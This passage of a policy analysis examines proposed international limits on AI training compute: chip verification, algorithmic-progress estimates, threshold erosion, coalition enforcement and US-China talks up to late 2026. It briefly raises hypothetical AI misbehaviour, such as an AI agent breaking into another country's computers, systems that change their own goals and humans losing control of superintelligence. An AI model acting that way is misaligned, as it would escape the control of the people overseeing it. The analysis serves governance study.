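Scher and Thiergart think that two rival governments would find it hard to agree on a facility for these reruns. The operator would have to trust the facility with valuable code and data, and the inspectors would have to trust its results. Rerunning an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and an operator might be able to hide something within them. Even a perfect rerun confirms only that the declared work is genuine, so inspectors still have to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

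### Security built into chips

Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read or change. The chip can then give an inspector cryptographic proof of which program it ran, without revealing a company's model or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this technology as needing more research before governments could rely on it, partly because the versions the paper describes couldn't protect a job spread across several chips. Nvidia had said it might add this protection, so the limit may no longer apply.

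Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors, or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart, presumably assuming that the work would be funded, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in late 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant hardware and trusted software needed for reliable chip readings did not yet exist.

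Each government would also have to believe that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single test could rule out such a flaw if the opponent were highly capable. Unlike faulty software, a sabotaged chip may be impossible to repair once in use.

### Inspectors at the site

Human inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide.

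This is convincing for a run that occupies a whole data centre for weeks, because such a run would need many engineers, interrupt other work and make the site's usage records hard to explain. It is less convincing for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which a large fleet could finish during one inspector's shift while still serving most of its customers. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful about physical access, but they warn that most of the methods they studied need years of development.

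If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, they can have the operator turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place, and a site that is off is much easier to monitor than one that is computing. But using this fallback often would shut down the services that monitoring was meant to preserve.

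## How fixed limits weaken over time

Even when inspectors enforce it, a fixed treaty limit allows more capable AI each year because developers learn to get more out of each FLOP, shift computing to activities the treaty doesn't count, and buy faster chips. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary so much that a fixed limit might remain effective for two years or for fifteen.

### How fast algorithms improve

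Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. The paper's data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, so the estimate describes the period before reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six for the yearly factor.

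Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another method:

1. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability.
2. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, they measured how far capability rises with training compute when the training recipe stays the same.
3. They measured how much the best models improve each year beyond what their extra compute explains.
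4. They converted that improvement into an equivalent saving in compute:

yearly saving = e^(b/k)

Here b is the yearly improvement at fixed compute, 0.297 points on their scale, and k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), an average of 0.168 points. The saving is therefore a factor of about six. This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only three model families. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

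MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure, 16× to 60× per year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The figure includes post-training and measures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to match results already achieved. In the forum discussion, a critic called it an overestimate. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the benchmark study, agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

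Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an estimate at the low end, with progress of a factor of about 1.6 a year if data and model size stay fixed. This excludes gains from choosing a better model size or using more data, which a developer under a treaty could still do.

Several estimates fall between three and four, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists one from Epoch AI, which is for training compute; one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which is a guess; and one from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on the falling price of running models.

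Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, though relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. It also says that much of the gain may come from better data. If so, a treaty that restricted only research on algorithms would miss an important cause of the decline. Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by including ways of selecting and generating data in their definition of AI methods.

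### What this does to a treaty's numbers

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five years will achieve what takes 2.4×10^26 FLOP now (3^5 = 243), which is about half the compute of the largest runs of late 2025. A limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip in about two and a half years to keep the capability it allows from rising.

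Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate under the treaty. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to stop this progress completely, but Rahman expects progress only to slow. After corresponding with them, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes a rate of only 1.5 under their agreement. The table applies the different rates to the same limits.

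| Yearly saving | Source | What 10^24 FLOP would match after five years | Time until 16 chips become one | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches the largest runs of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman, under a treaty | 7.6×10^24 | 6.8 years | 15 years |
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 10^25 | 5.9 years | 13 years |
| 3 | Ho's 2024 paper | 2.4×10^26 | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 7.8×10^27 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
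| 16 | MIRI, low | 10^30 | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI, high | 8×10^32 | 8 months | 1.5 years |

The five-year figures in the last two rows are hardly believable as forecasts. They extend a rate measured over about two years. Catching up is also probably easier than going beyond what anyone has built, because a developer that is behind can copy published methods or train on a better model's answers. Under a worldwide ban, no new frontier models would appear for others to copy, so the high rates apply better to matching today's best models than to reaching superintelligence.

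The last column shows the advantage of a low threshold. If training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, algorithms have to become about 500 times more efficient before a legal run can produce a model more capable than existing ones. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP provides no such margin.

An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and most of the rest to rebalancing model size against the amount of data.

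### Three ways around the count

The usual limits all count chips or operations, so none of them accounts for better algorithms. They account better, though unevenly, for other changes in how developers use hardware.

| Change | Training threshold | Speed cap | Production cap | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inference | Doesn't apply | Applies if it covers running models | Limits the total | Shows the chips but not their use |
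| More reinforcement learning | Applies if post-training counts | Applies if it covers training | Limits the total | Shows the chips but not their use |
| Training across distant sites | Applies, but violations are hard to find | Applies only if linked sites count as one | Limits the total | Helps if it includes small groups |
| Faster chips | Applies, but a violation takes less time | Applies | Applies if set in H100-equivalents | Helps if it records chip types |

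A developer can partly replace training compute with inference, which the training limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't restrict. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running at half of peak speed could perform about 3×10^27 FLOP of inference in a year, some 3,000 times that limit. The agreement's list of approved methods doesn't restrict this inference either, because it doesn't cover techniques such as prompting that leave the model's parameters unchanged.

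There is some evidence that the new uses of compute matter. Ho and colleagues find that before April 2024, capability rose by about 0.35 points a year, and afterwards by about 0.69. In data that end in late 2025, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These models can't explain the whole change, because the faster trend began several months before the first of them appeared. Still, a threshold based on the previous trend in early 2024 would soon have been too generous.

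Reinforcement learning is easier to cover because it changes the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues include it in their definition of a training run and apply the lower post-training limit to models that already exist. But the definition doesn't say whether the model's practice attempts, which are inference, count towards the total. If they don't, a developer could do most of the computation outside the limit. Negotiators could close this gap by adding a sentence, but inspectors would then have to find out how the output of ordinary inference was used.

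A cap on chips held or produced would restrict both activities, whatever the developer called them.

Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds by using groups of chips at distant sites, each too small to fall under the proposed monitoring rules, though this would cost more than using one data centre.

His model extrapolates well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of the kind he studied used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half of the 10^24 limit, and the experiments behind his main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters. He considers the general conclusion reliable but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data and is willing to run an illegal operation for up to two years as the risk of exposure grows.

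A cap on the computing speed of a single building would be the first rule to fail. A production cap would hold up better, because training spread across several sites is less efficient and needs more chips in total. For the same reason, Rahman considers a chip registry especially useful against this kind of training, provided it covers most of the world's computing.

Computing speed per dollar has grown about 37% a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Rahman cites. If the trend continued for five years, computing power equal to 16 H100s would cost about $100,000 instead of $500,000. A limit set in H100-equivalents would still count the new chips correctly, but many more people could afford to reach it, so inspectors would have many more owners to monitor.

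The gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.37 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the price of training a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of about 1,200 in five years, from $1 million to roughly $850. Rahman assumes slower growth under a treaty, 6% a year for hardware and 50% for software, which would reduce the price only to about $98,000.

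H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed, which matters most for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, so inference could keep growing under a fixed cap on FLOP/s.

### Why a weakening limit can still buy time

A limit can stop the growth in training compute even if it does nothing about algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report* puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

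On the scale devised by Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, similar to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year. By this rough measure, a step that now takes one year would take almost two. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same step could take anywhere from thirteen months to five and a half years.

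A strict limit on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. A training threshold doesn't limit the rest of that computing if each experiment stays below it, whereas a chip cap would make researchers choose between experiments. This is a strong argument for combining a chip cap with a training threshold.

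*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason for some optimism. Estimates for large models put the gain in algorithmic efficiency over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the paper finds that the gain at 10^16 FLOP could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. Many improvements seem to help only in large training runs. If so, ordinary computers would become dangerous much later than they would if efficiency tripled every year.

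That evidence comes from extremely small runs, however. An H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, and the treaties' thresholds are at least 100,000 times higher. The results are weak evidence on whether a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test how the rate changes with scale.

### Lowering the threshold

Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would both address this by letting somebody lower the limit as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler suggest revising domestic thresholds as often as every couple of months, and that the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office make such changes.

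How often a limit needs review depends on how fast it weakens. If what the limit allows in practice grows threefold a year, it would grow by 20% between reviews held every two months, which a reasonable safety margin could cover. At 60-fold a year, it would almost double in that time.

The technical body would also have to detect improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose that it test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see what a given amount of compute produces. It could compare the models on a common scale like the one Ho and colleagues built. In their simulations with moderate noise, this method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, so an alarm should lead to closer study before anyone tightens the rules.

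Lowering the threshold is much easier than enforcing the lower one. To offset five years of progress at a factor of three a year, the ban would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4×10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 48 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for hidden sites would fail first as the threshold fell. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would work for longer, but both would cost more as more people became able to break the rules. Eventually simpler chips would be enough to break them, and someone might be able to make those chips in a secret factory, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well.

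A lower threshold also does nothing about models already trained lawfully. The technical body would therefore have to act before a dangerous training method became widely known, on evidence that some governments would probably dispute. Either the United States or China could let an emergency change lapse after thirty days, and would have a motive to do so if its companies benefited from the higher limit.

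### Setting the limit by capability

A limit on what a model can do wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved. It would cover models trained with very little compute and models that became dangerous only through long inference. But regulators would again have to judge what a model could do before it was trained.

Some researchers would therefore combine several measures that are available earlier. Scholefield and colleagues list a model's parameter count, its design, and the amount and quality of its training data. Parameters are easy to count but closely track training compute, so they add little. Data quality would be more useful if Epoch AI is right about its importance, but it has no standard measure.

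Even when measured after training, a single score is a crude basis for a ban. Ho and colleagues note that results depend on the test setup, including how much compute the model may use at inference. Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted at coding and worse with images. A treaty would need separate limits for the abilities that matter most, such as automating AI research. These limits would work best as a second check on models below the compute threshold, which would still determine which training runs may start.

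### Counting more chips and slowing research

Counting more chips would be the most direct way to address scattered training. Rahman would go further than Scher and colleagues by requiring a report whenever anyone acquires, transfers or retires a chip. Like Barnett, he would also limit both the memory and the speed of unregistered groups of chips. If chips reported their locations, the authorities would notice when a large number stopped reporting at once.

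He expects slower internet connections and traffic monitoring to help little, and relies instead on whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. These measures have the advantage of not depending on a particular number of FLOP, but none of them stops the number of chips needed from falling.

Only controls on research address the algorithmic progress that weakens fixed limits. If MIRI's research restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the time until one chip could do the work that now takes 16 would rise from two and a half years to almost seven. Rahman's rate of 1.5 is an assumption, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work. Because so much past progress came from one change of design, even a ban that prevented nearly all research could fail if it missed a paper introducing another such change.

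Slower progress also has an awkward side effect. A developer gains nothing from a very long training run if a rival can start later with better chips, software and funding and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. At the rates he assumes under a treaty, it is about two years, which is also how long 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The research restrictions would keep the limit meaningful for longer, but they would also make it worthwhile to break the limit with a two-year training run.

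## Who would join and who would enforce

A government that did not join a treaty could ignore its limits. This is a worse problem for a superintelligence treaty than for most others, because one project in one country might cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. The table compares how five proposals deal with governments that do not join.

| Proposal | Members | Main incentive | Who enforces |
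|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Any country, starting with two | A promised share of the benefits of safe AI | Each government at home |
| Trager and colleagues' certification plan | Countries with approved AI regulation | Trade with members, possibly including chips | Importers and chip sellers |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | States that accept safeguards | Large supplies of the best AI chips | Chip exporters |
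| LaForge and Orr's market coalition | Middle powers such as India, Japan and EU members | More influence over AI companies | Importers |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Chips, computing and trade | Members, with measures up to disabling hardware |

### Everyone, two powers or a willing group

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country in the agreement, under a council that starts with only the United States and China. A small council can change the rules quickly, and they expect the two powers' influence to bring in nearly all other states.

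A universal treaty like Miotti and Wasil's would give smaller countries a more equal standing. But it would restrain little until the United States and China, which have about 82% of the world's AI compute, ratified it. A coalition of willing states could start sooner. Belfield's plan mainly needs the countries that make advanced chips, and LaForge and Orr's needs countries that buy AI services. Either group could pressure companies and small states, but neither could stop a large training run in the United States or China by itself.

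Public statements by the Chinese and US governments fit badly with a two-power council. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman stressed the UN's central role in governing AI and promised to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI.) But the two governments have negotiated directly with each other, so a bilateral council may suit them better than their statements suggest.

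### Taiwan

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the agreement by Scher and colleagues, lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the necessary participants because each controls a crucial part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan can't simply sign as the Netherlands can, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China claims it as its territory. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi Jinping pressed Trump on Taiwan when they met in November 2026, and that Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

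China would probably refuse to join a treaty that listed Taiwan as an equal member, but inspectors couldn't track most AI chips from the factory without Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which leaves open whether it is a state. A chip treaty could avoid the dispute over Taiwan's status in a similar way, by admitting it as a chip-producing territory.

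Choosing the inspectors would be harder, because China would want its own people to check TSMC's output and Taiwan would have good reason to keep Chinese officials out of its most valuable factories. A workable compromise might be to use inspectors from countries that both accept, with cameras whose footage China could see. Taiwan would also want compensation, because many people there regard the world's dependence on its chips as some protection against invasion, and a production cap would reduce that dependence.

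### What members would gain

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests encouraging countries to join by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical assistance and help cover their costs. Monitoring non-members is most expensive at the start, when there are many of them and few members to do the work. The United States and China would therefore pay for much of it before smaller countries joined.

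Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, chipmaking machines and some raw materials. Members would also refuse to buy AI services developed there. This would stop companies in those countries from undercutting competitors that have to pay for safety and inspections, and give companies in member countries less reason to lobby against joining.

Current American policy makes the offer of computing less attractive. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips there. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that days later Trump said he would not allow American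 companies to build data centres abroad. If he blocks them, many treaty members could use American computing only remotely, and the American government could cut them off during an unrelated dispute.

More American chips are also a weak inducement for China, which wants to stop depending on them. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China might value a guaranteed equal ceiling more, or relief from controls on chipmaking machines, but the agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the United States keep those controls.

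### From sanctions to disabling a site

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a gradual escalation against anyone who is credibly moving towards superintelligence. Members would start with sanctions, continue with cyber operations against the project, and finally seize or disable its hardware, or in extreme cases destroy it. They could take these steps against a country that had never joined or had lawfully withdrawn.

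The last steps resemble the sabotage threatened under MAIM, except that the target would know the limits in advance. But a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. Members that attacked a data centre in another country would need some other legal basis, such as self-defence or authorisation by the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, but even if they agreed, Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution.

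The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites as precedents the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. Both are good examples of governments acting against a country that broke widely shared rules, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Other countries can live with a nuclear-armed North Korea by deterring it, whereas deterrence would not help against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

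None of the penalties would work well against the two founders. Either could veto the council's measures, and sanctions severe enough to change American or Chinese policy would badly hurt the countries imposing them. The most credible penalty is for the other founder to restart its own AI development. That threat might deter a government that fears losing a race, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

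### Could a coalition restrain the countries outside it?

Many critics expect a halt to fail because cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones overtook them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one such project could undo everyone else's sacrifice. It also adds some dangers of its own to the list, including members that secretly move research abroad and experts who emigrate. It replies that the members could prevent this with several measures:

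1. They stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, who can't easily copy a supply chain this complicated.
2. They wait for the outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.
3. They monitor their own large clusters, including cloud services, so that outsiders can't rent the chips for forbidden work.
4. They forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and arrest researchers who move abroad to do it. They also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which makes them more expensive for others to hire.
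5. They share intelligence and take action against any project that continues.

This is convincing for a country that has few chips and no factories, but much less so for one that already has a large stock. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, countries other than the United States and China had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one of them kept 100,000 H100s and they all lasted four years, the chips could perform about 25 times as much computation as the largest training runs of late 2025. The members would have to persuade such a country to join, or get rid of its chips, long before they wore out.

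Better algorithms would also help countries outside the coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a country with a hundredth of the coalition's computing power could match the coalition's present abilities in about four years. It would probably take longer, because the country would have fewer experts and fewer chips for experiments.

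China is the hardest case because it has both chips and factories. Its domestic industry is small by American standards. Bessent says it is "probably many years behind", and the forecast cited earlier puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. But if Nvidia produced 15 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 4% would be 600,000. Running at half of peak 8-bit speed, these could match the largest training runs of late 2025 in under ten days.

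Chips wearing out would not solve this either. If chips last four years, making 600,000 a year would sustain a stock of 2.4 million, slightly more than China's estimated total at the end of 2025. A coalition blockade that cut off foreign memory would reduce Chinese production considerably. It could slow China's growth and keep it well behind, but it could not stop China from training a model far above the 10^24 FLOP limit. In November, Trump made a related point in defense of selling older chips to China: "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

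The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and says that hardly anyone else could make advanced chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all members. So the two powers could probably restrain the rest of the world if they agreed, but this argument doesn't show that an American-led coalition could restrain China. China's progress in chipmaking gives the United States a reason to negotiate early, while it still has advanced chips and chipmaking machines to offer.

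### Sovereignty and secrecy

A government gives up more sovereignty under a chip cap than under a use limit, because it loses hardware that it could have used for anything from hospitals to its armed forces. A use limit exposes more of its secrets, because inspectors who check what the chips compute learn much more than inspectors who only count them.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues combines elements of both approaches. Owners keep their chips, but only in approved places, and a foreign government can veto a training run on them. Many officials would find that veto as hard to accept as a cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on companies and financial markets.

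The United States and China would probably also prefer different kinds of rules. An equal chip cap would mainly restrict American owners, so the United States has reason to prefer a use limit. China has more reason to prefer the cap, because American inspectors enforcing a use limit would learn how good Chinese chips are, which China may well want to hide.

### The fear of abuse

Any government strong enough to enforce these rules could misuse them. Officials could declare a critic's research dangerous, deny computing power to a company that had offended them, or use interviews with researchers to monitor political opponents. Under the rules the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes, a researcher who fled abroad could still risk arrest. The danger is greater if a government already confuses its own survival with public safety. Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence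 Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party.

Scher and colleagues admit their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more of this risk. More capable AI could help a government watch everyone, spread propaganda and run a police state, so a halt would keep the worst of these tools from being built. They also say the research ban is narrow. Their agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

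This is a good reply to someone who expects much more powerful AI soon, but it works less well for present dangers, because the agreement leaves existing models in use and lets the police use them as freely as hospitals. Asylum also helps only researchers who can leave, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants governments to discourage experts from travelling to countries that break the rules. A court that could overturn decisions about banned research, and a public list of those decisions, would better protect researchers at home, though neither would help much in a country without independent courts.

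### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has adopted a chip cap or an international ban on training runs. The US government's main agreement with American AI companies is a White House accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force, and according to the Associated Press, the companies would police themselves. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but its reported terms do not limit chips or training.

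The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI that month during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi's visit to Washington soon afterwards, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

Lonergan argues that these are confidence-building measures, not arms control. The dialogue and the channel are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and leave both countries free to develop AI as before. They are meant to make each government's actions clearer to the other, so that an accident is less likely to start a conflict. That description seems right. The path that Scher and colleagues sketch includes chip tracking from its first stage, and neither government has publicly agreed to do that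 with the other.

Even the incident channel is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Triolo also says the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it.

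Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could later help with licensing, since inspectors from both countries would need tests they both trusted.

The next round of the China-US AI dialogue was due on 27 November 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November 2026, suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

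Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, again without details. Trump had opposed regulation, so the announcement is a change of tone, but so far other governments can't tell from it what either country would stop doing.

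Brookings and Tsinghua University published joint proposals in September on nuclear command and cyber operations. The proposals contain no limit on chips or training, although some websites then reported that a compute treaty was being developed.

The two countries' rivalry over chips continued during the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on overseas data centres. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who believes that will see a cap on American computing as dangerous in itself. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said that China is near enough to the United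 States to believe it can catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Some of the pressure for limits now comes from AI companies. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays calling for more caution in developing AI. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM strategy and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on 22 November that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is only one member of Congress, and the president has said he opposes anything that would "stifle" the technology.

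Prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber (*Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with a stake in the outcome set the pace, and preferred to rely on scientific evidence and the market.

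These are the views of advisers, and the Chinese government may be more flexible in a negotiation. The experts don't dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that AI had already begun to contribute to its own improvement. Gong suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. American and Chinese officials could discuss both without agreeing to slow down, and Triolo says the incident channel first needs compulsory reports from companies.
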